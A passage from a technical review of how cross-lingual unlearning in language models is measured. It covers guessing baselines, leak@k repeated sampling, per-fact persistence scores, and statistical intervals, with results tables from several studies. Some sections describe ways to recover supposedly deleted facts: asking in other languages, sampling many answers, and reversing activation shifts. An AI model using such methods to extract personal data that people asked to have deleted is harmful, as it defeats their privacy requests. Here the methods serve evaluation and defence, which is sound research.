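| Average | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The German and Hindi averages differ by 0.08, but results vary with the wording by 0.19 within German and 0.24 within Hindi. With one wording per language, the researchers could have found anything from 0.13 less residual access in Hindi to 0.30 more. Such a comparison would be weak evidence that the model retains more of the facts in Hindi.

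Adding more facts reduces only some of this variation. If an awkward phrase makes one question harder and another easier, the effects tend to cancel over hundreds of questions. But a bias remains if a translator consistently turns direct questions into requests in one language. Each way of asking therefore has to cover the whole test.

For five of CLLPU's six methods, the average score on forgotten facts is only 0.3 to 3.0 points higher in the other languages than in the source language, while rewording changed scores by as much as 3.7 points. All six differences are in the same direction, and each score averages four wordings, so the pattern may well be real, but differences this small are weak evidence of incomplete transfer. The 51-point gap between the two directions for Bengali and English is far too large for rewording of this kind to explain.

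Changing the script can change the test result for the same language. After UNLEARN removed facts from Llama 3 in English, the model failed the test in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning* for native-script Hindi (p = 0.040) but passed it for Romanized Hindi (p = 0.174). Reports on whether forgetting extended to Hindi should therefore name the script.

Some of the apparent effect of language may come from sentence structure. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah et al. (2026) found that grammatical similarity was the best predictor of transfer, though a weak one. Researchers could test the effect of sentence structure within English by asking "Helena Vasqueira was born in which city?", which is closer to the Hindi word order. If that question recovered the birthplace about as often as the Hindi one, they would have less reason to attribute the leak to Hindi itself.

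## Telling recall from guessing in weak languages

A model may fail a German question after unlearning because it could hardly answer in German before. Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) the TOFU facts in English only. Before any unlearning, the model scored 93 out of 100 on English questions, but only 14 in Chinese, 11 in German, 15 in Russian and 10 in Turkish. Some of those points may come from lucky guesses, so a low score in these languages after unlearning is weak evidence that the model has forgotten anything.

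### How far a low score can fall

Xiang and colleagues taught some copies of the model in one language and others in several. They then removed the facts about two authors at a time, using one or more languages, and asked the questions in all five languages. Their main removal method trains the model to refuse. They repeated each removal with five different sets of authors.

The table shows the English-taught model before and after unlearning in English. The ranges are 95 percent intervals.

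| Language of the question | Before | After | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 90 (87 to 93) | 97% |
| Chinese | 14 | 10 | 4 (−1 to 9) | 29% |
| German | 11 | 4 | 7 (4 to 10) | 64% |
| Russian | 15 | 6 | 9 (7 to 11) | 60% |
| Turkish | 10 | 6 | 4 (3 to 5) | 40% |

The German loss of 7 points, compared with 90 in English, suggests that forgetting barely carried over, but the same loss is 64 percent in relative terms, which suggests that most of it did.

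Which is closer to the truth depends on how a model without the facts would score in German, and the study has no such reference model. If that model scored 0, the residual access in German would be 4/11, or 0.36. If it scored 4, the residual access would be zero. If it scored 8, only 3 of the fine-tuned model's 11 points would reflect real recall, and the unlearned model's score of 4 would be well below the guessing rate.

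In the same experiment with Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), the English-taught model scored 86 in German before unlearning and 13 afterwards. This 73-point drop is far better evidence that forgetting reached German than Qwen's lower final score of 4, although it comes from a single run.

Low starting scores also weaken some of the study's conclusions about related languages. Xiang and colleagues report that unlearning in English transfers better to Russian, a distant relative of English, than to Chinese. In the English-taught Qwen, the evidence for this is a loss of 9 points in Russian and 4 in Chinese, with overlapping intervals.

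A Qwen model taught in all five languages is a better test, because it scored between 92 and 100 in each before unlearning. After unlearning in English, its score fell by 49 points in Turkish, 45 in German, 19 in Russian and 8 in Chinese. The large drops in Turkish and German support the study's other claim, that a shared script helps unlearning transfer between languages, since Turkish uses the Latin alphabet but is unrelated to English. The intervals for Russian and Chinese still overlap, so the evidence that language family matters remains weak.

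### Measuring the guessing rate

The simplest baseline is the model's score before it learns the facts. Xiang and colleagues measured this to check that their models had not already seen TOFU. Before learning the facts, Qwen scored 0.44 on a version of ROUGE-L that measures how much of the expected answer appears in the reply. That is high for a model that knows none of the facts, but TOFU's answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question. The figure can't serve as a baseline for the German score of 11 because it comes from a different scorer and Xiang and colleagues don't report it by language.

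Skow and colleagues compare likelihoods before and after teaching in each language. When both the question and the answer were in a language other than the teaching language, the likelihood of the correct answer rose by an average of 0.14 for Tiny Aya, 0.10 for Qwen3 and 0.03 for Llama 3. Llama 3's low likelihoods in these languages after unlearning therefore mostly reflect how little it had learned in them.

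A model's score before teaching can still understate how well it would guess afterwards. Training on authors outside the forget set teaches the model how TOFU's answers are phrased and which answers are common, and this helps it guess about authors it has never read about. The reference model gets the same training without the forget set, so it is the better baseline.

In CLLPU, Shao and colleagues' reference model gave exactly the expected answer to 7.35 percent of questions about facts it had never seen, compared with 70 percent for the fine-tuned model. An unlearned model that scores 7 percent therefore shows no sign of recall. A score of 1 percent suggests that the model is avoiding the answers or has become too damaged to guess.

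The guessing rate can also vary by language. A judge model accepted 16.7 percent of the reference model's answers in English and an average of 13.0 percent in the other nine languages. Suppose the reference model scores 17 percent in English and 8 percent in Swahili, and an unlearned model scores 15 percent in both. Its 15 percent is below the guessing rate in English but almost twice the rate in Swahili.

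### Correcting multiple-choice scores for chance

For multiple-choice questions, researchers can estimate the guessing rate without a reference model. If each question has *m* options, the corrected score is

(accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The table shows it for Llama on Belebele, a reading test with four options per question. Skow and colleagues used this test to check their models' general ability.

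| Language | Accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83.6% | 0.78 |
| Swahili | 36.9% | 0.16 |
| Igbo | 25.7% | 0.01 |
| Somali | 25.2% | 0.00 |
| Portuguese | 22.9% | −0.03 |

Llama seems to have almost a third of its English ability in Igbo before the correction for guessing, but almost none after it. A multiple-choice unlearning test in Igbo could not detect forgetting in this model, because there would be almost no recall to lose.

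The Portuguese result is more likely due to a fault in the prompt, or in the way the program read the answer, than to an inability to read Portuguese. Llama scored 57.3 percent in Spanish, and Portuguese was one of the five languages in the Tensor in which it gained most from being taught facts in other languages. The correction shows that a score is no better than chance, but finding out why requires looking at the answers.

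Correcting for chance doesn't change residual access. Suppose the fine-tuned, reference and unlearned models score 70, 40 and 55 percent on four-option questions. Residual access is (55 − 40)/(70 − 40), or 0.5. The corrected scores are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, which also give 0.5. The correction cancels out because it is applied equally to all three models. It matters most in studies that lack a reference model and report only the share of the original score that remains. In this example, that share is 79 percent before correction and 67 percent after.

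### Retained facts in the same language

Unlearning can also make a model worse at German in general, which lowers its score without removing any particular fact. Questions about retained facts in German can detect this. For the English-taught Qwen after English unlearning, Xiang and colleagues obtained these results:

| Language of the question | Facts to forget | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93 → 3 | 92 → 85 |
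| Chinese | 14 → 10 | 9 → 9 |
| German | 11 → 4 | 17 → 16 |
| Russian | 15 → 6 | 12 → 11 |
| Turkish | 10 → 6 | 8 → 7 |

In Russian, the model lost 9 of its 15 points on the facts to forget but only 1 of 12 on the retained facts. General damage to its Russian can't account for that difference. The German results show the same contrast, so unlearning in English did affect the model's knowledge of these authors in other languages, even though the scores were low from the start.

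This control can't separate lost recall from lost guesses. A model that has learned to refuse questions about two authors will also stop guessing about them, while still guessing about everyone else. Some of the 7 points lost in German may therefore have been lucky guesses, and only a reference model can show how many.

### Minimum access

Another safeguard is to require a minimum level of access. The Tensor requires an average likelihood of at least 0.10 in the fine-tuned model and a gain of at least 0.05. When the question and answer were both in a language other than the teaching language, 65.3 percent of languages met both thresholds for Tiny Aya, 65.5 percent for Qwen and 29.6 percent for Llama.

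For those percentages, Skow and colleagues measure the gain over the model before teaching, but when they analyze which languages keep the most access, they measure it over the reference model. The second measure is stricter if training on the retained facts improves guessing. Suppose the likelihood is 0.02 before teaching, 0.09 in the reference model and 0.12 in the fine-tuned model. The language passes on the first measure, with a gain of 0.10, but fails on the second, with a gain of 0.03, because most of the increase came from learning how such answers usually look.

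The minimum is necessary because the formula for residual access divides by the gap between the fine-tuned and reference models. The table compares a strong language with one that barely qualifies.

| | Fine-tuned | Reference | Unlearned | Residual access | If the unlearned score shifts by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong language | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 to 0.41 |
| Weak language | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 |

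A slightly different choice of questions could cause a shift of 0.01, which hardly matters in the strong language but raises or lowers the result by half in the weak one. A language can therefore pass the Tensor's rule and still have a very uncertain score.

Averaging residual access across languages makes this worse, because it gives both languages the same weight. Suppose unlearning removes nothing in the strong language, so its residual access is 1, while the likelihood in the weak language falls to 0.05, for a residual access of −1. The average is 0, which looks like perfect forgetting. Adding up the gaps before dividing avoids this. The combined gap above the reference scores was 0.75 before unlearning and is 0.65 after, so residual access is 0.87. But strong languages then dominate the result, so researchers should also report each language separately.

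Requiring languages to meet a minimum also narrows what a study covers. Llama's averages describe fewer than a third of the other languages, mostly those it handles best, and its "worst language" is only the worst of those that qualified. The excluded languages are untested, so a user might still get a fact by asking in one of them and requesting the answer in English.

### Answers that are easy to guess

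Some questions reveal much about their answers. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked several versions of a small Llama model for the full name of a TOFU author born in Tel Aviv on May 25, 1930. The answer is Moshe Ben-David. The reference model, whose training data did not include him, answered "Amos Golan", a plausible Israeli name. A model unlearned with BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, answered "Yitzhak Ben-David". The surname could be a trace of the training data, but it is also common in Israel, so a single answer can't show whether the model recalled it or guessed.

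Frequent answers have a similar effect. If a fifth of the fathers in a benchmark are doctors, a model that always answers "doctor" will be right 20 percent of the time. The reference model can learn this habit from the retained authors, but the model before teaching can't. The habit may also carry over better to some languages than others. A model might recognize Vasqueira as a Portuguese name in Latin letters but not in Devanagari (वास्केइरा), which would make its guesses about her birthplace better in German than in Hindi.

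One way to measure how much a name hints at the answer is to ask about people who have similar names but don't appear in the training data. If the unlearned model gives Lisbon as the birthplace of an unknown Inês Carvalhal as often as it does for Helena Vasqueira, its answers about Vasqueira are probably guesses.

On multiple-choice questions, a model may pick one position in the list more often than the others, regardless of the option's content. If the correct answer is A in 40 percent of the questions, a model that always picks A scores 40 percent. The chance correction would give it 0.20, although its choices don't depend on the facts. Placing each correct answer in every position equally often lowers this model's score to the chance level.

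### Asking the same question many times

Most unlearning tests take the most probable token at each step, so the model always gives the same answer to a question. Chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of *k* sampled answers. If a scorer marks each answer right or wrong, leak@k is the chance that at least one is right.

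To estimate it, they generate 200 answers to each question. If *c* of them are right, the estimate for that question is

1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This is the share of all possible groups of *k* answers that contain at least one right answer. It varies less than the result from a single group.

The chance of at least one correct guess rises with the number of tries, as it does with the number of rewordings. A model that guesses right 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. A high leak@k is therefore evidence of recall only if it exceeds the reference model's.

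The table gives results on English TOFU questions for Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), with unrestricted sampling. An inference model checked whether each answer implied the correct one. The last two columns are calculated from these scores using the residual access formula.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers | Residual access, 1 answer | Residual access, 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
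| Fine-tuned | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | −0.50 | −0.27 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | −1.41 | −2.20 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. But the reference model is counted as leaking 62 percent of the facts in 128 tries, though it was never trained on any of them, which weakens that conclusion. The results are still evidence against gradient difference and NPO, which have higher leakage scores than the reference model at every number of tries. BLUR-NPO scores lower than the reference model throughout.

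RULE, the team's own method, repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. After RULE, the model scores 4 percent in 128 tries, far below what a model without the facts would score by guessing. This means the model has learned to avoid the right answers, though someone who wants a name never to appear may prefer that result.

Part of the reference model's score may come from scorer mistakes, which also accumulate over repeated tries. If the scorer accepts 1 percent of wrong answers at random, a model that is always wrong has a 72 percent chance of appearing to leak a fact within 128 tries.

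The chance of guessing right also differs between questions. If the reference model had a 16.9 percent chance on every question, it would answer 77 percent of them correctly at least once in eight tries. It did so for only 38 percent, so its correct answers must come mainly from a smaller group of easy questions. Removing those questions would make the test more sensitive.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that the accuracy of a model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26 percent on WMDP's biology questions, however many answers they sampled. A model that guessed at random each time would find the right one of four options within eight tries 90 percent of the time, so this model seems to have kept choosing the same option for each question, perhaps the same letter throughout. When the team added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as option E, the model chose it more than 90 percent of the time.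 This may also reflect a preference for that position, since Gu and colleagues found that similar models chose an irrelevant sentence about as often.

The study tested only English, but repeated sampling could be useful in weak languages, where differences between models are hard to see from single answers. Suppose the reference model answers 5 percent of Hindi questions correctly and the unlearned model 8 percent, with the same chance on every question. The difference is only 3 points for one answer, but after 20 tries the models have answered 64 and 81 percent of the questions correctly at least once, a 17-point difference. After 128 tries, both are close to 100 percent, so the difference is gone. The results also depend on the sampling settings, since leakage on TOFU barely rose with the number of tries when the team restricted sampling to the most probable tokens.

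### Asking for the answer in another language

A model may know a fact but be unable to express it in the language of the question. Xiang and colleagues tested this, apparently before any unlearning, by telling the model to answer in the language it was taught in. This raised the score of the Qwen model taught in English by 61 points on German questions, 30 on Russian, 29 on Chinese and 27 on Turkish. If the German baseline was again 11, the new score was about 72, far too high for guessing. The model had understood the German questions and linked them to what it had learned in English, but had difficulty producing the answers in German.

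All 20 combinations of teaching language and question language improved, by 5 to 61 points. The model's internal activity fits the same explanation. Its representations of a question in two languages stayed similar through most layers and diverged in the last ones, which produce the answer. Asking for the answer in English reduced this divergence.

This also helps explain a surprising result of unlearning in a weak language. A Qwen model taught in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish but only 11 in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. English questions were strongly connected to the Turkish facts, even though the model answered them poorly. Unlearning also tended to transfer more between language pairs with larger gains from switching, with a correlation of 0.50.

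Shao and colleagues found the opposite effect in CLLPU. When they kept the language of the question fixed and told the unlearned models to answer in another language, the average ROUGE-L score on facts the models were supposed to forget in every language fell from 0.066 to 0.024. They conclude that asking and answering in the same language is the stricter test of forgetting.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the contrast:

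| | Xiang and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages of teaching | One | All ten |
| State of the model | Apparently before unlearning | After unlearning |
| Language requested for the answer | The language of teaching | Any of the other nine |
| Scorer | Inference model | Word overlap |
| Effect of switching | Gains of 5 to 61 points | Fall from 0.066 to 0.024 |

In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, switching languages lets the model answer in the only language in which it learned the facts. CLLPU's model learned every fact in every language, so switching only makes the task harder, because the model must answer in a different language from the question. Scores on retained facts also fell, and Shao and colleagues accept that this added difficulty explains part of the result.

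The scorer may add to the difference. If the model ignores the instruction and gives the right answer in the language of the question, word overlap may give it no credit, while a multilingual inference model can still credit the meaning. The reference model averages 0.208 when it answers in the language of the question, so CLLPU's scores were already well below the level of guessing before the switch. Their fall from 0.066 to 0.024 therefore doesn't show that switching would hide facts a model still retains.

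If a model learned a fact in one language, a test should include questions in other languages with answers in the teaching language. This also makes more languages testable. In the Tensor's comparison of learning and unlearning, all 173 other languages met the minimum when only the question was in the new language, but only 36 to 117 did, depending on the model, when both the question and the answer were. The fine-tuned and reference models should get the same instruction, since it may improve guesses as well as recall.

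Xiang and colleagues also recovered answers by changing the model's internal activity. They unlearned a different set of authors and measured how this shifted the model's representations of English questions. They then subtracted that shift from the original unlearned model's representations while it answered. This restored about half of the lost score for Qwen and 90 percent for Gemma, and it brought back some answers in the other four languages. Random changes of the same size did much less. They tuned the strength of the change on the forgotten facts, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an attacker would typically achieve. Undoing the refusals may also make the model guess again. The recovery in English is too large for guessing to explain, but in a language where the fine-tuned model scored only 11, a few lucky guesses could account for much of the recovery.

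## Deciding whether one fact is gone in all languages

Someone who asks a company to delete a home address from its model wants the address gone in every language. Most results so far are averages for one language at a time, which can't show whether a particular fact is gone in all of them.

### Why ten good averages are not enough

The removal rates for individual languages do not determine how many facts are gone in all of them. Suppose unlearning removes 95 percent of the facts in each of ten languages. If the same 5 percent remains in every language, 95 percent of the facts are gone everywhere. If failures are independent across languages, the share is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If a different 5 percent remains in each language, with no overlap, the share is only 50 percent.

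Failures to forget a fact are probably partly correlated across languages. A fact that the model learned especially well may survive in several languages, whereas a translation or scoring error usually affects only one. Researchers have to compare each fact's results across languages to see how often failures coincide.

### Two scores that follow each fact

*Knowledge Beyond Language*, by some of the μ²-Bench researchers, introduces two scores for this purpose. Both start from a table with a row for each fact and a column for each language. The average forgetting of fact *i* over *L* languages is

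Sᵢ = 1 − (1/L) Σ s(i, l)

where s(i, l) is 1 if a judge model accepts the answer to fact *i* in language *l*, and 0 if it doesn't. Another version uses answer likelihood for s.

The Knowledge Separability Score measures how well Sᵢ separates the facts to forget from the facts to keep. Its main form is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fact to forget has a higher Sᵢ than a randomly chosen fact to keep, with ties counting as half.

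The Knowledge Persistence Score measures how often a fact that seems gone in one language is still available in another. For languages *a* and *b*,

ps(a, b) = (facts to forget that are wrong in a but right in b) / (facts to forget that are wrong in a)

The score for language *a* is the average of ps(a, b) over the other languages, and lower is better.

This example uses four facts about Helena Vasqueira, whom the model should forget, and four about Grace Field, whom it should remember. A 1 marks a correct answer.

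| Fact | English | German | Hindi | Spanish | Sᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasqueira, birthplace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vasqueira, year of birth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Vasqueira, genre | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Vasqueira, father's job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Field, birthplace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Field, year of birth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Field, genre | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
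| Field, father's job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Pairing each of the four Vasqueira facts with each Field fact gives 16 pairs. The Vasqueira fact has the higher Sᵢ in 13 pairs and ties in three. Counting each tie as half, separability is 14.5/16, or 0.91. In English, the model gets all four Vasqueira facts wrong. It gets one of the four right in each of the other languages, so persistence starting from English is 0.25. In German, the model gets three facts wrong. It gets one of these three right in Hindi, one in Spanish and none in English, so persistence starting from German is 0.22.

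Now suppose the three surviving answers all concern Vasqueira's year of birth. The removal rate in each language is unchanged, but a user can recover only one fact instead of three. Separability still worsens slightly, to 0.88, because that one fact now looks like a retained one. Persistence stays at 0.25 from English but drops to 0 from German, Hindi or Spanish. The persistence score can therefore show that failures fall on the same facts, but not when it is measured from a language in which every fact is gone.

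### How a leak can earn a high score

A fact that survives in one language out of eight has an Sᵢ of 0.875, which looks like nearly complete forgetting. But if someone asked for their address to be deleted, this is a failure, because a user who asks in that language still gets the address. Separability doesn't correct this, because it is a perfect 1 when every fact to forget survives in exactly one of eight languages and every fact to keep survives in at least two. A user could still recover every fact the model was supposed to forget.

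The likelihood version of separability can be even more misleading. If unlearning lowers the likelihood of every targeted answer from 0.99 to 0.90 and leaves the retained answers at 0.99, separability is again 1, but the model would probably still give all the answers. Separability measures whether unlearning affected the targeted facts differently from the retained ones, so testing for forgetting also requires an absolute measure.

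A model that answers every question with gibberish has a persistence of 0, the best possible score, so persistence is meaningful only if the model still answers questions about the retained facts correctly.

### What the experiments found

*Knowledge Beyond Language* used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and 19 facts about each of 200 invented people. The model learned and unlearned the facts in eight languages, with Afrikaans and Spanish held out. The table gives results based on written answers for forgetting two people (38 facts). Persistence is averaged over the eight starting languages.

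| Method | Separability, taught languages | Separability, held-out languages | Persistence in other taught languages | Persistence in held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.50 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Gradient difference | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| NPO | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Pruning | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

After gradient ascent, when the model got a fact wrong in one taught language, it still got it right in another 46 percent of the time, so testing in a single language would have greatly overstated how much it had forgotten. Separability was lower in the held-out languages for every method. Persistence was lower there too, probably because the model knew fewer of the facts in Afrikaans and Spanish to begin with.

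Pruning, which deletes the parts of the network most active on the facts to forget, seems to match NPO on separability and beat it on persistence, but it also made the model forget many facts about other people. *Knowledge Beyond Language* also reports the area under a precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to this damage when the forget set is small. On that measure NPO scored 0.48 and pruning only 0.08. The measure is more sensitive because the retained facts far outnumber the targeted ones. A cutoff that catches 90 percent of the 38 targeted facts and 10 percent of the 3,762 retained ones flags about 34 targeted facts and 376 retained ones, so only 8 percent of the flagged facts are targets.

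When the model had to forget ten people instead of two, NPO's separability in the taught languages fell from 0.91 to 0.59 and its persistence rose from 0.15 to 0.31. The researchers conclude that larger requests are harder to carry out. However, they also cut NPO's learning rate by about two thirds for the larger request, and they chose every checkpoint by the likelihood of the retained answers. The drop therefore reflects how much forgetting they could achieve while limiting damage to the retained answers, and more aggressive training might have removed more.

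Persistence also depended on the starting language. For NPO with two people, it was 0.07 from English and 0.18 from Russian. With ten people, it was 0.17 from English and 0.40 from Tamil. A fact missing in English was more likely to be missing elsewhere, perhaps because English is Llama's strongest language, so a failure there is less often due to weak language skills. Scoring may also contribute, because the researchers translated each answer into English before judging it. If the translation spoils a correct Tamil answer, the fact counts as gone in Tamil and persistent everywhere else. The persistence score does not use a reference model to subtract such errors.

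The persistence score becomes unstable when few answers are wrong, as with the fine-tuned model. In an appendix table that appears to cover this model, the values for the two-person set are mostly 0 or 1. A model that has forgotten nothing gets very few questions wrong in any language, so its score is a share of only one or two facts and can hardly take any other value.

In μ²-Bench, Hwang and colleagues compare separability with that of a reference model, which shows differences that average forgetting doesn't. When they used LingTea and NPO to remove two people from Gemma 3, the average likelihoods in the first group of teaching languages were similar, at 45 percent for LingTea and 48 percent for NPO. But separability based on likelihood was 20 percent below the reference model's for LingTea and only 5 percent below for NPO. After LingTea, the model had probably forgotten some facts thoroughly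 and others hardly at all.

### Counting facts recoverable in any language

We can assess a deletion request more directly by using the same table of facts and languages to calculate the share of targeted facts with at least one correct answer (Sᵢ below 1). None of the multilingual experiments described above appears to report this share.

The published scores give only a rough range for how many facts a user could recover by asking in other languages. For NPO with two people, when the model got a fact wrong in English, it got it right in the other seven taught languages 7 percent of the time on average. A user who tried all seven could recover anywhere from 7 percent of these facts, if the same ones survived in every language, to 49 percent, if different ones survived in each.

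The mean over languages is still useful for comparing methods, and the worst language shows where a method is weakest. But the share of facts recoverable in the worst language is only a minimum for the share recoverable in at least one language. If 5 percent of the facts can be recovered in that language, different facts may be recoverable in others, which would make the total higher.

The share of facts recoverable in at least one language cannot fall as a test adds languages. Guessing alone can raise it, as it can when a model gets repeated tries. For example, Shao and colleagues' reference model guessed the exact answer to 7.35 percent of the questions about the facts to be forgotten. The table shows the effect of adding languages if correct answers in different languages are independent.

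| Languages tested | Recoverable at least once, 5% leak in each language | Recoverable at least once, guessing right 7.35% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7% |
| 2 | 10% | 14% |
| 5 | 23% | 32% |
| 10 | 40% | 53% |
| 20 | 64% | 78% |

Guesses are unlikely to be fully independent across languages. A model that infers Lisbon from the name Vasqueira may do so in several languages, so correct guesses would rise more slowly as languages are added. Measuring how much more slowly requires giving the reference model the same test. Suppose ten languages together recover 98 percent of the facts from the fine-tuned model, 40 percent from the reference model and 52 percent from the unlearned model. Residual access is then (52 − 40)/(98 − 40), or 0.21, although more than half of the facts appeared to leak.

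Requiring correct answers in two languages would reduce the effect of guessing. With ten languages and independent guesses, the reference model would meet this requirement for 16 percent of the facts, compared with 53 percent if one correct answer were enough. But this rule would miss a fact that the model remembers in only one language. A better check is to ask again, with new wordings, in the language where the model answered correctly, because a lucky guess is less likely to recur than a remembered fact.

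### How much fifty facts can show

With 50 facts in each language, a measured leak rate is only a rough estimate. The usual 95 percent interval is p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the measured leak rate and *n* is the number of facts. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests and found that these intervals were too narrow. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which adjusts for small samples.

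| Facts leaked out of 50 | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7% |
| 2 | −1% to 9% | 1% to 13% |
| 5 | 2% to 18% | 4% to 21% |
| 25 | 36% to 64% | 37% to 63% |

The first row matters most for unlearning, where the goal is zero leaks. When no leaks are observed, the usual formula gives an uncertainty of zero, even though a true leak rate of 7 percent would be compatible with the result.

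Both intervals assume that the facts are independent, but facts about the same author are not, because unlearning may work well on one author and badly on another. If a test has *m* questions about each author, and results for the same author have a correlation of ρ, then *n* questions carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, the 40 questions about each pair of authors in Xiang and colleagues' tests would carry about as much information as eight independent questions.

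A common remedy is to resample whole authors, keeping each author's questions in all languages together. Researchers draw authors at random, allowing repeats, until they have as many as in the original test, then recompute the score. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95 percent of the scores as the confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this resampling for grouped questions.

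Resampling can't make up for having too few authors. With two, there are only three possible draws: the first author twice, the second twice, or one of each. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate produced reliable intervals at all sample sizes. Repeating the experiment with different authors is even more informative, and Xiang and colleagues did this with five pairs. In the English-taught Qwen, unlearning in Turkish lowered the score on English questions by 16 points, with an interval of ±13, so the true drop could be anywhere from 3 to 29 points.

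### The worst of many noisy languages

Picking the worst language adds its own bias. Suppose the true leak rate is 10 percent in every language and researchers test 50 facts in each. Some languages will look worse than others by chance. The highest measured rate will average 17 percent with ten languages and 22 percent with 100. Testing more languages therefore tends to raise the worst language's measured rate, even if the unlearning is equally good.

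In Skow and colleagues' results in the Tensor, the worst language under SimNPO varied widely from model to model, roughly as one would expect if noise often decided the result. Under RMU, the worst language was Russian in more than a third of the models, which chance explains poorly.

To avoid the bias, researchers can identify the worst language on half of the authors and measure its leak rate on the other half. Skow and colleagues similarly pick the best trio of source languages from runs with four different orders of the training data, then evaluate it on a run with a fifth order.

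Testing each language separately for a leak also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of ten independent tests has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. *evalci* offers two standard corrections. Holm's method compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the languages it flags. It misses fewer real leaks, so it is better for screening a long list of languages.

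With either correction, finding no significant leak is still not evidence that the model has forgotten the fact. Stricter thresholds make real leaks harder to detect, and for a privacy request, missing a leak is usually worse than a false alarm. To claim that no language leaks much, researchers need an upper limit on the leak rate that holds for all the languages at once. If they test 50 independent facts in one language and find no leaks, they can say with 95 percent confidence that its leak rate is below 6 percent. If they test 50 in each of ten languages and again find none, the joint limit is 10 percent, and for 174 languages it is 15 percent.

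Counting the facts recoverable in at least one language avoids choosing a worst language, because each fact is counted once as recoverable or not. This method still requires many facts. In the earlier example, a user could recover 52 percent of the facts from the unlearned model and 40 percent from the reference model. With 50 independent facts per model, the 95 percent interval for the 12-point difference runs from about −7 to 31 points, so the unlearned model might retain nothing. With 500 facts per model, the interval runs from about 6 to 18 points.

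## Tests on natural documents and real people

Most of the experiments so far teach a model invented facts and remove them soon afterwards, but a real deletion request concerns something the model learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on web pages, books and other text.

### What changes when the facts are real

A fact about a famous person may appear in thousands of documents in dozens of languages. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces an English benchmark of knowledge about famous people. Jin and colleagues argue that nobody could find every document containing such a fact, and the developers of most open models don't release their pretraining data. Researchers therefore can't train a reference model without the fact, and they have no ready-made unlearning examples. RWKU supplies only the person's name and the original model, so Jin and colleagues have that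 model write passages about the person and use them for unlearning.

Real people's names also already appear in the model's training data, sometimes in several spellings. Chinese text may call Stephen King 斯蒂芬·金 or 史蒂芬·金, and some of his novels appeared under the name Richard Bachman. If a translator picks a rare spelling, the model may not link it to the person, and a test that uses only one name may miss knowledge stored under another.

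Real facts are also connected to many others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* warns that a fact presumed forgotten can persist through related information. A model that no longer names Portland as King's birthplace might still say he comes from the largest city in Maine.

### News documents in eight languages

Skow and colleagues tested COVER, their method for choosing source languages, on 100 news documents from LORELEI, a program for language technology in emergencies. The documents have human translations, and the test covers English, Hindi, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Vietnamese. According to ISLRN's *LORELEI Multiway Translated Text*, a catalogue entry for part of the corpus, translators worked mainly from English news. The text is therefore probably natural only in English.

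Although these documents are real, the team must have fine-tuned models on them first, because calculating residual access requires a fine-tuned model. The reference model's pretraining data may also have included some of the English originals, in which case the score covers only what fine-tuning added.

The table compares COVER with an average trio of source languages. Residual access is measured in the languages left out of unlearning. For LORELEI, it is calculated from rounded percentages, so it could be off by up to 0.05.

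| Material | Model | Residual access, average trio | Reduction with COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU questions, two requests | Tiny Aya | 0.37 to 0.39 | 27% |
| TOFU questions, two requests | Qwen3 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 13% |
| LUME documents | Qwen3 | 0.41 | 21% |
| LORELEI, from the beginning of a document | Tiny Aya | 0.75 | 6.1% |
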